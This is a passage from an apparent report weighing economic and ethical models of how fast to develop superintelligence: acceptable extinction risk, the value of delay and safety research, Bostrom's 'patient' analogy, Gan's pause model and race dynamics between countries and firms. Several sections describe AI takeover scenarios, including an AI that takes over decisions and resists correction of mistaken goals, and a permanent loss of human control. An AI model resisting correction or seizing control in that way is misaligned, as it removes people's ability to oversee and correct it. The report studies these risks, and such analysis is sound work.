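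This is a trade between how long later people live and whether any exist, which makes sense on the total view. In Jones's models, people who are never born have no separate claim to weigh against the longer lives of those who are. The models also treat a certainty that 10% of people die the same as a 10% chance that everyone does. Jones notes this and says that many people's instinct to treat the two differently could justify more caution. The difference is greatest for future generations, who could still be born if 10% of people died but not if everyone did.

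A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objects that Jones greatly overvalues risky options because he leaves out the vast future that extinction would destroy. The objection is right only if humanity could have that future without AI. If people could settle other planets in a thousand years using ordinary technology, extinction would destroy that prospect, while AI would only make it happen sooner. But if only superintelligence could get them there, that future is one of the gains from AI and a reason to accept more risk.

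### A threshold of one in 100,000

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach far more cautious conclusions from a similar calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the important decisions. Its goals may be wrong from the start, or they may be good at first but turn out to be mistaken later, when the AI resists correction. If each failure has a 30% chance, the total chance of catastrophe after a takeover is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. Growiec and Prettner think that explosive growth requires such a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back, and therefore that people can't have the greatest riches without facing this danger.

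One analysis compares growth of 30% a year with AI to 1.75% without it, and discounts the future at 3%. The largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with logarithmic utility, but about one in 100,000 with a risk aversion of 2. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, it would be worth having only if people could expect at least 379 years first. If the danger kept rising as people consumed more, AI would never be worth having.

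Jones also uses a risk aversion of 2, yet his highest acceptable risk is 5% to 7% if AI only makes people richer. Most of the difference comes from how a year of life is valued. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero for someone at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With their utility function, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones's figure, based on the values policymakers use, is six years. If we put six into their formula, the acceptable risk rises from one in 100,000 to about 8%, and the 379 years fall to about 85. Their figure of one in 100,000 is therefore poor evidence that AI must be almost perfectly safe to be worth having, though 8% is still lower than many experts' estimates of the danger.

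Their findings on the value of safety hold up better. Under logarithmic utility, the assumption most favourable to gambling, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption permanently to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. (With Jones's value of life, the figure would be about 80%.) This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30% a year would make up the loss in about seven years. Anyone willing to make that sacrifice should be at least as willing to wait seven years for AI, if waiting removed the same risk.

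### What safety is worth to people alive now

In his later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. His main estimate gives no weight to future generations. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

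How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's central case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, research could at most halve that risk, and spending a whole year's output would achieve half of the possible reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If we also count the welfare of a future population the size of today's, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output.

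Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, again ignoring future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third, it was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Even in the central case, the best level would be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective as he assumes. Nobody knows how effective it would be, so the 15.8% figure is much less secure than the more general finding that small reductions in risk are worth a great deal.

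Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares Jones's advice with what the United States spends on protecting the Earth from asteroids. She estimates that this spending makes sense only if an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the value Jones uses for the same period. To explain the gap, she suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the cost to others, since anyone who deflects an asteroid protects the whole planet. The same temptation exists between generations, because later people would benefit most from a safer transition but can't help pay for it.

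In slides on the paper, Jones says the risk might be reduced by slowing down and investing in safety research, or by concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research.

### Better than no AI, worse than a slower path

The 29% threshold in Jones's table comes from comparing AI only with having no AI. A danger below 29% therefore doesn't mean that humanity should press ahead, because a slower path could be better still.

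We can see this by putting the invented example into Jones's second model, with a risk aversion of 2, growth of 10% and a halved death rate after success. Let us count lasting bad rule as equal to extinction, so that fast development fails 25% of the time and development twenty years slower fails 12% of the time. The background hazard applies for as long as there is no superintelligence. If we give a world that never builds superintelligence a score of 100, the results are

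- no superintelligence: 100
- fast development: 111
- development 20 years slower: 119

Fast development is a better bet than never building superintelligence, but a worse bet than building it more slowly. The slower path is better even though the calculation discounts the future and includes the harm from twenty years of lower growth, higher mortality and background danger on that path. But if the extra twenty years reduced the chance of failure only from 25% to 21%, fast development would be slightly better.

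A less extreme baseline also shortens the time it is worth running a dangerous AI. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, Tom Houlden assumes the economy keeps growing by 2% a year after people switch the AI off. With almost logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk worth taking from about 31% to 14%, because the alternative to running it is better.

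The mistake of comparing advanced AI only with no AI matters most when the threshold for acceptable risk is highest. Someone with almost logarithmic utility who expected infinite riches could accept a 75% chance of catastrophe over having no AI at all. But they would still be foolish to take that chance if a slower path cut it to 8%, as in a scenario that Gan (2026) models in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

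## Counting what later generations lose if the gains come later

Jones's models discount the future, so people who live several centuries from now barely affect his results. If we give those people full weight, a delay to superintelligence could look like a terrible loss. If a good future would last until some fixed date, starting it twenty years late would make it twenty years shorter. How much that matters depends on how long the future is and on what humanity gains by waiting.

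### Potential lives lost to delay

Bostrom raised this problem in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He imagined that humanity could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, with ten billion people around each of its roughly ten trillion stars. About 10<sup>23</sup> people would then be alive at once, so every second of delay would mean losing about 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. On the total view, this seems to imply that humanity should hurry.

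Bostrom concluded that it should be careful instead. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so on the total view a cut of one percentage point in existential risk is worth a delay of about that length. He saw that speed matters more to someone who counts only existing people, because they have to live long enough to enjoy the gains. (According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on *astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase for what extinction would destroy, though Bostrom's title refers to the cost of delay.)

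The argument depends only on how the delay compares with the length of the future, so it doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that a typical species lasts about a million years and that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. A twenty-year delay is 1/50,000 of a million-year future. Ord also defends giving later years full weight. People may be impatient about their own pleasures, but experiments suggest they are roughly indifferent to when benefits reach others.

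### Moving progress a year earlier

In his essay for Forethought, Ord asks what would happen if all kinds of progress, including science, wealth and moral norms, came a year earlier. He thinks the answer depends on what eventually ends humanity, whereas the usual answer is that life would be better at nearly every later date.

To see why, suppose human life as a whole is worth 1 point a year today, rises by a point each decade until it reaches 10 after ninety years, and stays there until humanity ends. If each of the nine rises comes a year sooner, people gain nine points in total.

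If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, nothing else changes. Ord describes the gain as a swap, in which humanity skips a year at today's quality and gets an extra year at the final quality. This gives the same answer, 10 − 1 = 9. In general, the gain is roughly

(*v*<sub>end</sub> − *v*<sub>now</sub>) × the number of years gained

where *v* is the value of a year of human life as a whole. The length of the future doesn't appear in the formula, so the gain is nine points whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million.

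Progress might also bring humanity's end forward, for example if people were bound to destroy themselves soon after inventing a particular weapon. People would still gain nine points during the climb, but humanity would lose its last year, worth ten, for a net loss of one point. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets you to the great songs sooner but means you hear one song fewer.

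In this example, with a fixed end, people who live during the climb over the next ninety years lose all nine points from a year's delay. People who live between the climb and the end lose nothing, because life in 2300 is worth 10 points a year whether or not progress came early. Every later generation would lose from the delay only if life kept improving.

Ord says clearly that he isn't arguing against progress. His point is also consistent with the claim that progress is better than standing still, so it doesn't support never building superintelligence.

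### When AI could set the end date

Bringing AI forward isn't necessarily bad, even though AI could itself end humanity, which makes the end movable. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction whenever it arrives, and that if humanity survives, some outside event ends it on a fixed date. Moving everything a year earlier then gives an 80% chance of gaining nine points and a 20% chance of losing one, for an expected gain of seven. Someone who favors haste can accept everything Ord says about movable ends and still want AI sooner, as long as arriving sooner doesn't make AI more dangerous.

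However, a very small extra risk of extinction would cancel a gain of seven points. If humanity would otherwise have 10,000 years at ten points a year, extinction would eliminate about 100,000 points, so an extra risk of about one in 14,000 would cancel the benefit of getting AI a year earlier.

Fast AI development is also unlikely to fit the assumption in Ord's simple model that everything moves forward together. It might bring capable systems forward by years while laws, treaties and safety research advance much less. Ord calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress". He warns that if advancing all progress would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse.

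Even if AI would make progress permanently faster, building it sooner may only bring the gains forward. Ord distinguishes a permanent speed-up from a one-off advance, but points out that if a speed-up was going to happen anyway, causing it sooner is only an advance. Agriculture, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought it forward rather than making it possible. Similarly, superintelligence might make progress permanently faster than in a world that never builds it, but progress would be only about twenty years ahead of a world that builds it twenty years later.

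### Betting that the end is fixed

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies that we should act as if the end is fixed, even if we don't know which kind of end to expect. The paper argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably less wise, didn't last as long and never spread far from Earth, so futures with a fixed end contain most of the value. If the two kinds of future are equally likely, we should choose what works best in the more valuable kind, which is faster progress.

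This reply is partly right. With equal odds, a year's advance in the example has an expected gain of four points, and it would be worthwhile whenever the final quality was more than twice today's. But the point about humanity lasting longer doesn't help, because the gain from a year's advance doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. The reply therefore depends on the final years being better or having many more people in them.

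The essay also describes how the bet could fail. If self-inflicted endings are fifteen times as likely as fixed ones, but futures with a fixed end are only ten times as valuable, slowing down is better. According to the essay, going faster could also make a self-inflicted ending more likely. This seems the more serious problem for AI, because the bet assumes that the odds don't depend on speed, and the dispute about AI is largely over whether they do.

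Ord considers another possible defence, that progress could lengthen humanity's future by protecting it from natural disasters. He doubts that this would achieve much, because the natural risk of extinction is already low and progress seems to be adding larger risks of its own. (His simplest model also leaves out the chance that moving faster lets humanity skip some danger it would otherwise have faced while waiting.)

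### Why Bostrom's patient is in a hurry

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who already exist, which makes speed much more important. He compares them to a patient with advanced heart disease, whose chance of dying on any given day is small but adds up. A bypass operation might kill the patient at once or give him many more years in better health. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but he might die before one arrives.

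Bostrom's 97% threshold for launching now rather than never comes from comparing 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence with 1,400 after a successful launch. He gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. The threshold depends heavily on AI being able to reverse ageing. If a successful launch gave people 60 remaining years rather than 1,400, the threshold would be 33%.

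To find the best time to launch, Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a steady percentage every year. The wait that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the answer is negative, they should launch immediately.

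Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. The two effects almost cancel, so the best wait is only eight months. The table gives the best wait in other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
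|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The forum version of Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years in the top right corner, but a commenter spotted that the formula gives 31.4.)

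The waits are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly, but not so slowly that waiting is pointless. Changing other assumptions can change the answer a lot. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting future years at 3% changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the advice goes back to launching immediately.

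In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after companies have built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that companies should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before using it fully.

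### The cost that only the living bear

The urgency in Bostrom's basic formula comes from the 2.5% of existing people who die during each year of waiting. If their death rate before the launch were already as low as it would be afterwards, the formula's denominator would be zero, and it would give no launch date. People would lose no life expectancy by waiting for the risk to fall further.

Bostrom thinks that if we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch advanced AI, since most of us could expect to live that long. In one of his cases, with an 80% starting risk, the best pause is about six years. It rises to 34 years if the death rate falls to its post-launch level and he halves the discount rate. The remaining pressure to launch comes from impatience and wanting a better life sooner.

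People born in 2200 can't die in the 2030s while waiting for a cure. We can redo Bostrom's calculation for them by replacing his patient with a humanity that would otherwise last another 10,000 years. We count every year after a successful launch equally, give the waiting years no value and ignore other catastrophes. If the risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to about 51 years, by which time the risk is about 0.1%. If humanity would last a million years, the best wait is about 94 years.

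So even someone who cares mainly about the distant future should not wait forever. Eventually the remaining risk is so small that another year of safety work removes less danger than the lost year is worth. (It is doubtful that safety research could go on cutting the risk by a tenth every year for half a century, and the answer depends on that.)

A commenter on Bostrom's forum post tried a compromise in which existing people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Under this compromise, the wait is at least four years in every case in Bostrom's basic table. About a quarter of the people now alive would die during the 11-year wait, so the sacrifice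 is larger than it sounds. Average life expectancy falls by only a tenth because those who live to see the launch are more likely to survive it.

### How much the 2026 paper leaves out

Häggström finds the focus on existing people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make philosophers take the far future seriously. He calls Bostrom's statement that he leaves the impersonal view for later work a "deniability clause", because if anyone objects that the advice is reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the later work might come too late.

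Bostrom told critics on the forum that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and so worth studying separately. He also writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. These qualifications seem a reasonable defence of the models, but they are a weaker defence of the abstract, where he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery without qualification. The comparison is badly wrong for people not yet born, because they don't have the disease and will never exist if the operation fails.

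Another commenter asks what would have happened if every earlier generation had reasoned like Bostrom's patient. People in 1700 were dying too. If an alchemist had offered them a small chance of living for centuries and a large chance of killing everyone, they might have accepted by the same calculation, which would have left out later generations, including us.

The same discussion contains evidence that most people put themselves and their families first. A defender of the paper cites a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and his colleagues, in which people who were simply asked about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. He adds that birth rates are falling worldwide. A critic answers that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Both can be right, because people might care about later generations without caring enough to give up a cure for their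 parents. Evidence of how much people care about posterity also doesn't settle how much they should.

### How long the future has to be

The invented example lets us compare the two losses directly. Fast development fails 25% of the time, through extinction or lasting bad rule, and development twenty years slower fails 12% of the time. Let *T* be the number of years from now until some fixed date on which humanity would end anyway. We count failure as worth nothing and every year after a success as equally good, and again ignore background risk and the value of the waiting years. Slower development is then better for later generations if

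0.88 × (*T* − 20) > 0.75 × *T*

which is true if *T* is more than about 135 years. Twenty years is a large part of a short future, but beyond 135 years the extra 13 percentage points of safety are worth more.

The threshold rises steeply if the delay buys less safety.

| Chance of failure after a 20-year delay, down from 25% | How long the future must be for the delay to pay |
|---|---|
| 12% | More than about 135 years |
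| 20% | More than 320 years |
| 24% | More than 1,520 years |
| 24.9% | More than about 15,000 years |
| 25% | No length is enough |

If the delay reduces the risk by only one percentage point, the future must last more than 1,520 years for the delay to be worthwhile. Someone who expects humanity to last a million years should readily accept the delay, but someone who expects it to last a thousand years whatever happens should reject it. This matters for Barnett's suggestion that preventing an AI takeover might preserve human control for only a few more centuries. If it preserved human control for 300 years, a 13-point reduction in risk would still justify the delay, but a one-point reduction would not.

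The 135-year threshold also depends on the simplifications. If the waiting years are half as good as the years after success, the threshold falls to about 58 years. If the value of each year grows steadily from zero, perhaps because humanity keeps spreading into space, the years lost at the end are the best ones, and the threshold rises to about 260 years. If delaying the transition by twenty years also delays humanity's end by twenty years, later generations lose no good years, so any reduction in risk makes the delay worthwhile.

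None of this would apply if slower development turned into a permanent ban, because later generations would lose every benefit that only superintelligence could give them.

### When the living and the unborn want different speeds

We can put the same two paths into Bostrom's basic model to see which one people alive today would want. Fast development gives them a 75% chance of 1,400 more years, or 1,050 years on average. If they wait twenty years, about 39% of them die before the launch, and the average falls to about 763 years, even though the launch is much safer. So existing people do better on the fast path, while later generations do better on the slower one if the future is longer than 135 years.

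The conflict depends on AI delivering radical life extension. If success gave existing people an average of 60 more years, they would expect about 45 years on the fast path and 48 on the slower one. They would then prefer to wait for their own sake, and later generations would want the same. On these figures, existing people would prefer the fast path only if success gave them more than about 73 years on average.

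People alive today also have different interests in when advanced AI arrives. Bostrom points out that old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off is therefore a reason to go faster. This is a serious argument against simply adding up years. A woman dying at 45 in a poor country is worse off than almost anyone born in 2200 would be after a successful transition, and a twenty-year delay would take away her only chance of a cure for their sake. But if the transition fails because people rushed it, she probably dies anyway, and people born under lasting bad rule may be worse off than she was.

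Many people would also choose to wait for reasons other than their own survival. An old man might prefer a later launch because he loves his grandchildren, who have longer to live. Bostrom thinks that such feelings roughly cancel out, because young people love their grandparents and may want an earlier launch for them. That may be true among living relatives, but a woman alive today can also care about her unborn great-grandchildren, who can't yet care about her. Counting this concern would make the living willing to wait longer.

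## Estimating how much safety extra time would buy

In the invented example, taking twenty years longer halves the chance that AI causes extinction, from 20% to 10%. But if companies spent those years selling their existing models and then built superintelligence as they had planned, it would probably be about as dangerous as before. Slower development offers the same gains at lower risk only if people use the time to learn how to make the transition safer, so we need to know how they would learn this and how fast.

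### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of finding out whether a technology is dangerous. People can learn by doing, which means scaling it up and seeing what happens, or by waiting, which means holding its scale fixed while evidence comes in. Scaling up may irreversibly spread a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits of a safe one.

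As an invented example, suppose a new system has a 95% chance of being safe and a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth 100 points if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Anything that happens a year later counts for 10% less.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release it fully now | 45 |
| Wait a year and find out whether it is dangerous | 85.5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release it | 40.5 |
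| Release a tenth now, with a tenth of the possible harm, and the rest in a year if it is safe | 81.5 |
| Release a tenth now, with all of the possible harm, and the rest in a year if it is safe | 36.5 |

Waiting nearly doubles the value of the system if research can reveal the danger, and lowers it slightly if research can't. A small release does almost as well as waiting if small releases do little harm. If a small release can do as much harm as a full one, it is the worst plan in the table.

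Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a company that may know more than the regulator does, and may gain more than society from success or lose less from failure. They prove that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the best worst-case guarantee. This is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator sets based on the evidence so far. The regulator puts the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself. The cap restrains a reckless company. A company that chooses to stay below the cap probably has bad news or wants to be able to hold back if bad news arrives, and in either case society also benefits from its caution. The regulator therefore doesn't need to discover everything the company knows.

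They also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This property is useful in a dispute about AI because a slowdown might have to outlast several governments.

The theorem doesn't determine how fast the limit should be. That depends on how much people would learn by waiting, which the regulator has to know from another source. Waiting can also give people time to develop safeguards. In an extension of the model, these may make a dangerous technology safe, though this happens more slowly once people have scaled it up.

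### What a final failure teaches

Barnett doubts that a pause would teach anybody much. He thinks technologies become safe through use, so he expects a halt mostly to interrupt that process. He says that current models appear ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of conversations, and that the only reason to suspect they are pretending is that it is logically possible.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gives the usual reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Judging a system's safety after the fact doesn't work if a single failure is irreversible, because nobody gets to build the next version. The group therefore wants independent assessors to estimate in advance how much danger each company's work will create.

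Barnett and the forecasters disagree mainly about how much ordinary, correctable failures teach us about one that can't be corrected. Barnett's method and research during a pause both work if lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones, and both may fail if those lessons don't.

### A model of one year's delay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built the most detailed model of how much safety extra time might add. It covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to the first that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

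At full speed, an AI company in the model devotes half of its computing power, or compute, to making its AI models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control, and the danger of it has two parts. *State risk* builds up for as long as a model of a given ability is in use. *Transition risk* comes from moving to a stronger model, however long the move takes. The chance of catastrophe in a short period is proportional to

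(state risk + transition risk × pace) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. If the company slows down, it spreads the same transition risk over more months and adds extra months of state risk. Slowing down therefore makes catastrophe more likely unless something else changes. Safety research can change it by raising *S*, which lowers both kinds of danger for every later model.

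The crucial unknown is how productive safety research is. In Gan's main scenario, a month of it at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later danger, so the danger halves about every eight months. Devoting all compute to safety research gives it twenty times as much but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, so the danger halves about every three months.

Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that the chance of catastrophe across three leading companies never exceeds about 5% a month and that no stage of development comes more than a year late, since a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety research, the state risk of the final model would be 57 times too high. Bringing it down takes nearly six halvings, which would take at least 17 of the regulator's 30 months even with all the compute devoted to safety research. So if research is less than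 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

One policy that comes close to this limit is *learn-then-replay*. For the first year, the company stops improving its models and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original plan a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so the plan takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety research.

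Both promises hold under this policy as long as research is at least 69% as productive as the main scenario assumes. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if research is as productive as assumed, and 8% if it is only 69% as productive. At full speed, the chance is 75% in the main scenario and would be higher if research were less productive.

To gain this safety, customers go without AI services for 30 months. They lose everything they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of what they would have received over five years, because AI services grow so quickly that most of the five-year value comes at the end. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could learn for seven and a half months instead of twelve and leave some compute for customers. Customers would then lose about 4% over five years, and the chance of catastrophe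 would be 8%.

Gan's model also includes Barnett's way of learning. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute and comes, for example, from studying models in use. In one scenario, a company pauses for a year at the best moment and then returns to full speed. The chance of catastrophe falls by about 12 percentage points if all the company's compute serves customers during the pause, and by about 55 points if the compute from capability research goes to safety research instead. Gan chose the even split for illustration, so these results can't refute Barnett, but they show how much the value of a pause could depend on how the company uses its compute, even when the pause's length and timing are the same.

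### When to use the time

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with the research. Gan agrees that the danger comes late, with three-quarters of it in the last three months, but in his main scenario the best time to pause is at the start. Safety knowledge gained early protects every later model, and the company waits while its models are still fairly harmless. By about month 16, the company already has a dangerous model, so another month of waiting at the usual level of research adds more danger than it removes.

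Waiting to pause has a noticeable advantage only when research becomes three times as productive over time and half of the early knowledge stops applying to later models. Starting the pause in month nine is then best and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause, so a company that pauses too early gives up little, at least in this scenario.

### Where the figures come from

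These numbers all rest on guesses rather than measurements of what safety researchers have achieved. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. It also guessed that strict regulation could lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that regulation as a one-year pause and calculated that research would have to reduce the risk by 8.3% a month to have this effect. He calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates".

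Many people would start from a lower risk. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10%. If full speed carried a 10% risk and research worked equally well, learn-then-replay at its minimum productivity would leave a risk of about 0.6%. The extra year would then reduce the risk by about nine percentage points instead of 67. Barnett would accept a year's delay for a ten-point reduction, so on these assumptions he should find the decision close. But he thinks the risk is lower and that waiting would barely reduce it.

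If he is right about waiting, some slowdowns would increase the risk of catastrophe. In a version of the scenario where research achieves nothing, limiting the compute for capability research enough to delay development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points. Making companies do their AI research with much older models raises it by about 17 points.

Some rules work much worse than others if safety research is unproductive. Suppose research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, and full speed still carries a 75% risk. A cap on the monthly danger would then delay development by more than four years and raise the overall risk by 20 percentage points, because a smaller danger would last much longer. Reserving a quarter of all compute for safety research would still delay development by a year and would lower the risk by 15 points. A government that doesn't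 know how productive research is might therefore prefer to set the share of compute that companies spend on safety, even though its main concern is the danger itself.

In the report's invented example, research reduces the risk of extinction far more slowly than Gan assumes. The risk halves over twenty years, falling by about 3.4% a year, whereas Gan assumes companies can halve it in eight months. If research is as productive as he assumes, a delay of a year or two would capture most of the benefit, while no delay would help if research achieves nothing. A twenty-year delay makes sense only if research reduces the risk slowly but keeps doing so.

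### What people would do with the time

The length of delay needed also depends on who does the research. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the problem quickly, so he hopes AI systems can do much of the work. A treaty that stopped companies from running advanced models would prevent this. He therefore wants any restraint to allow safety research on real systems.

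Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an open-ended treaty, would use the time to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that even today's geniuses could do the safety research. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because somebody would have to invent the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to solve the problem. Another route would be to copy human brains into computers, where they could think much faster, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people are working directly on that.

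Carlsmith also suggests, as a rough test, that another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than a certain threshold. He puts the threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, and it is higher if we count the deaths of people now alive as well as other threats to humanity's survival. He thinks a few years of research could easily pass this test, though perhaps not several decades. Bostrom reached delays of similar length by counting only existing people. The invented example's reduction of ten points in twenty years averages half a point a year, which is within Carlsmith's range, so whether it passes depends on whom we count.

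He criticises some of his own allies for sometimes failing to ask how much safer each extra year makes the transition. They write as if restraint would be worthwhile even at a 1% risk, or demand near-proof of safety before anyone proceeds.

### Whether rivals would wait

A delay adds no safety if one country waits while another builds superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks this situation may be more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does, so both rush and end up worse off.

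He imagines two countries, one of them yours. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If the other country does, the chance is 60%, perhaps because you trust your own engineers more. If neither rushes, it is 10%. Suppose a surviving world is worth 100 points if your country leads it, 50 if the other country does, and 75 if it is shared, while extinction is worth nothing. If both rush, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the expected result for your country.

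| | The other country goes slowly | The other country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country goes slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
| Your country rushes | 50 | 35 |

Each country does better to rush if the other rushes, and to go slowly if the other goes slowly. This is true even if it is purely selfish, since winning the race isn't worth an extra 40% chance of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to give up. On these figures, a country should go slowly if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that the other will. Even imperfect inspections could therefore make a big difference.

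The result depends on how much each country fears the other's victory. If a country thought a world led by its rival was as bad as extinction, it might value a shared world at only 50 points. Going slowly together would then be worth 45 points and rushing alone 50, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If a shared world is always valued halfway between victory and defeat, going slowly together is better than rushing alone only when a world led by the rival is worth more than about 11 points. So the two countries don't have to like each other, but neither can see defeat as nearly as bad as extinction.

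Carlsmith stresses that governments may have false beliefs. A government that doesn't think AI could cause extinction will rush whatever the other does, and won't want an agreement either. A model of the race from RAND, an American research institute, is less encouraging than his example, since it suggests that countries' incentives will continue to favour acceleration. Carlsmith argues that leaders who assume the other side will rush may bring about the race they fear, though he doesn't predict restraint.

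He thinks a large coalition could watch chips and data centres well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a system that could end the world. Secret improvements in methods would make a pause of several decades much harder to police, and heavier enforcement could concentrate power. But on Gan's figures, the first year or two of a pause would be the most valuable anyway.

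Companies, like countries, race to develop AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to win but leaves less for safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the winner is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that drops out may still suffer a catastrophe caused by a competitor.

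In that situation, telling each firm how dangerous the race is won't end it. According to the model, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances. A merger would also put AI in fewer hands, so the transition might be less fair even if it were safer.

### The pauses and proposals of 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss slowing down in practical terms. In June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models, so that research and institutions could keep up. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes this sentence and questions whether anyone should take it seriously, since a pause would be convenient for a company already taking in billions of dollars. That is a fair reason to consider companies' actions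 as well as their statements.

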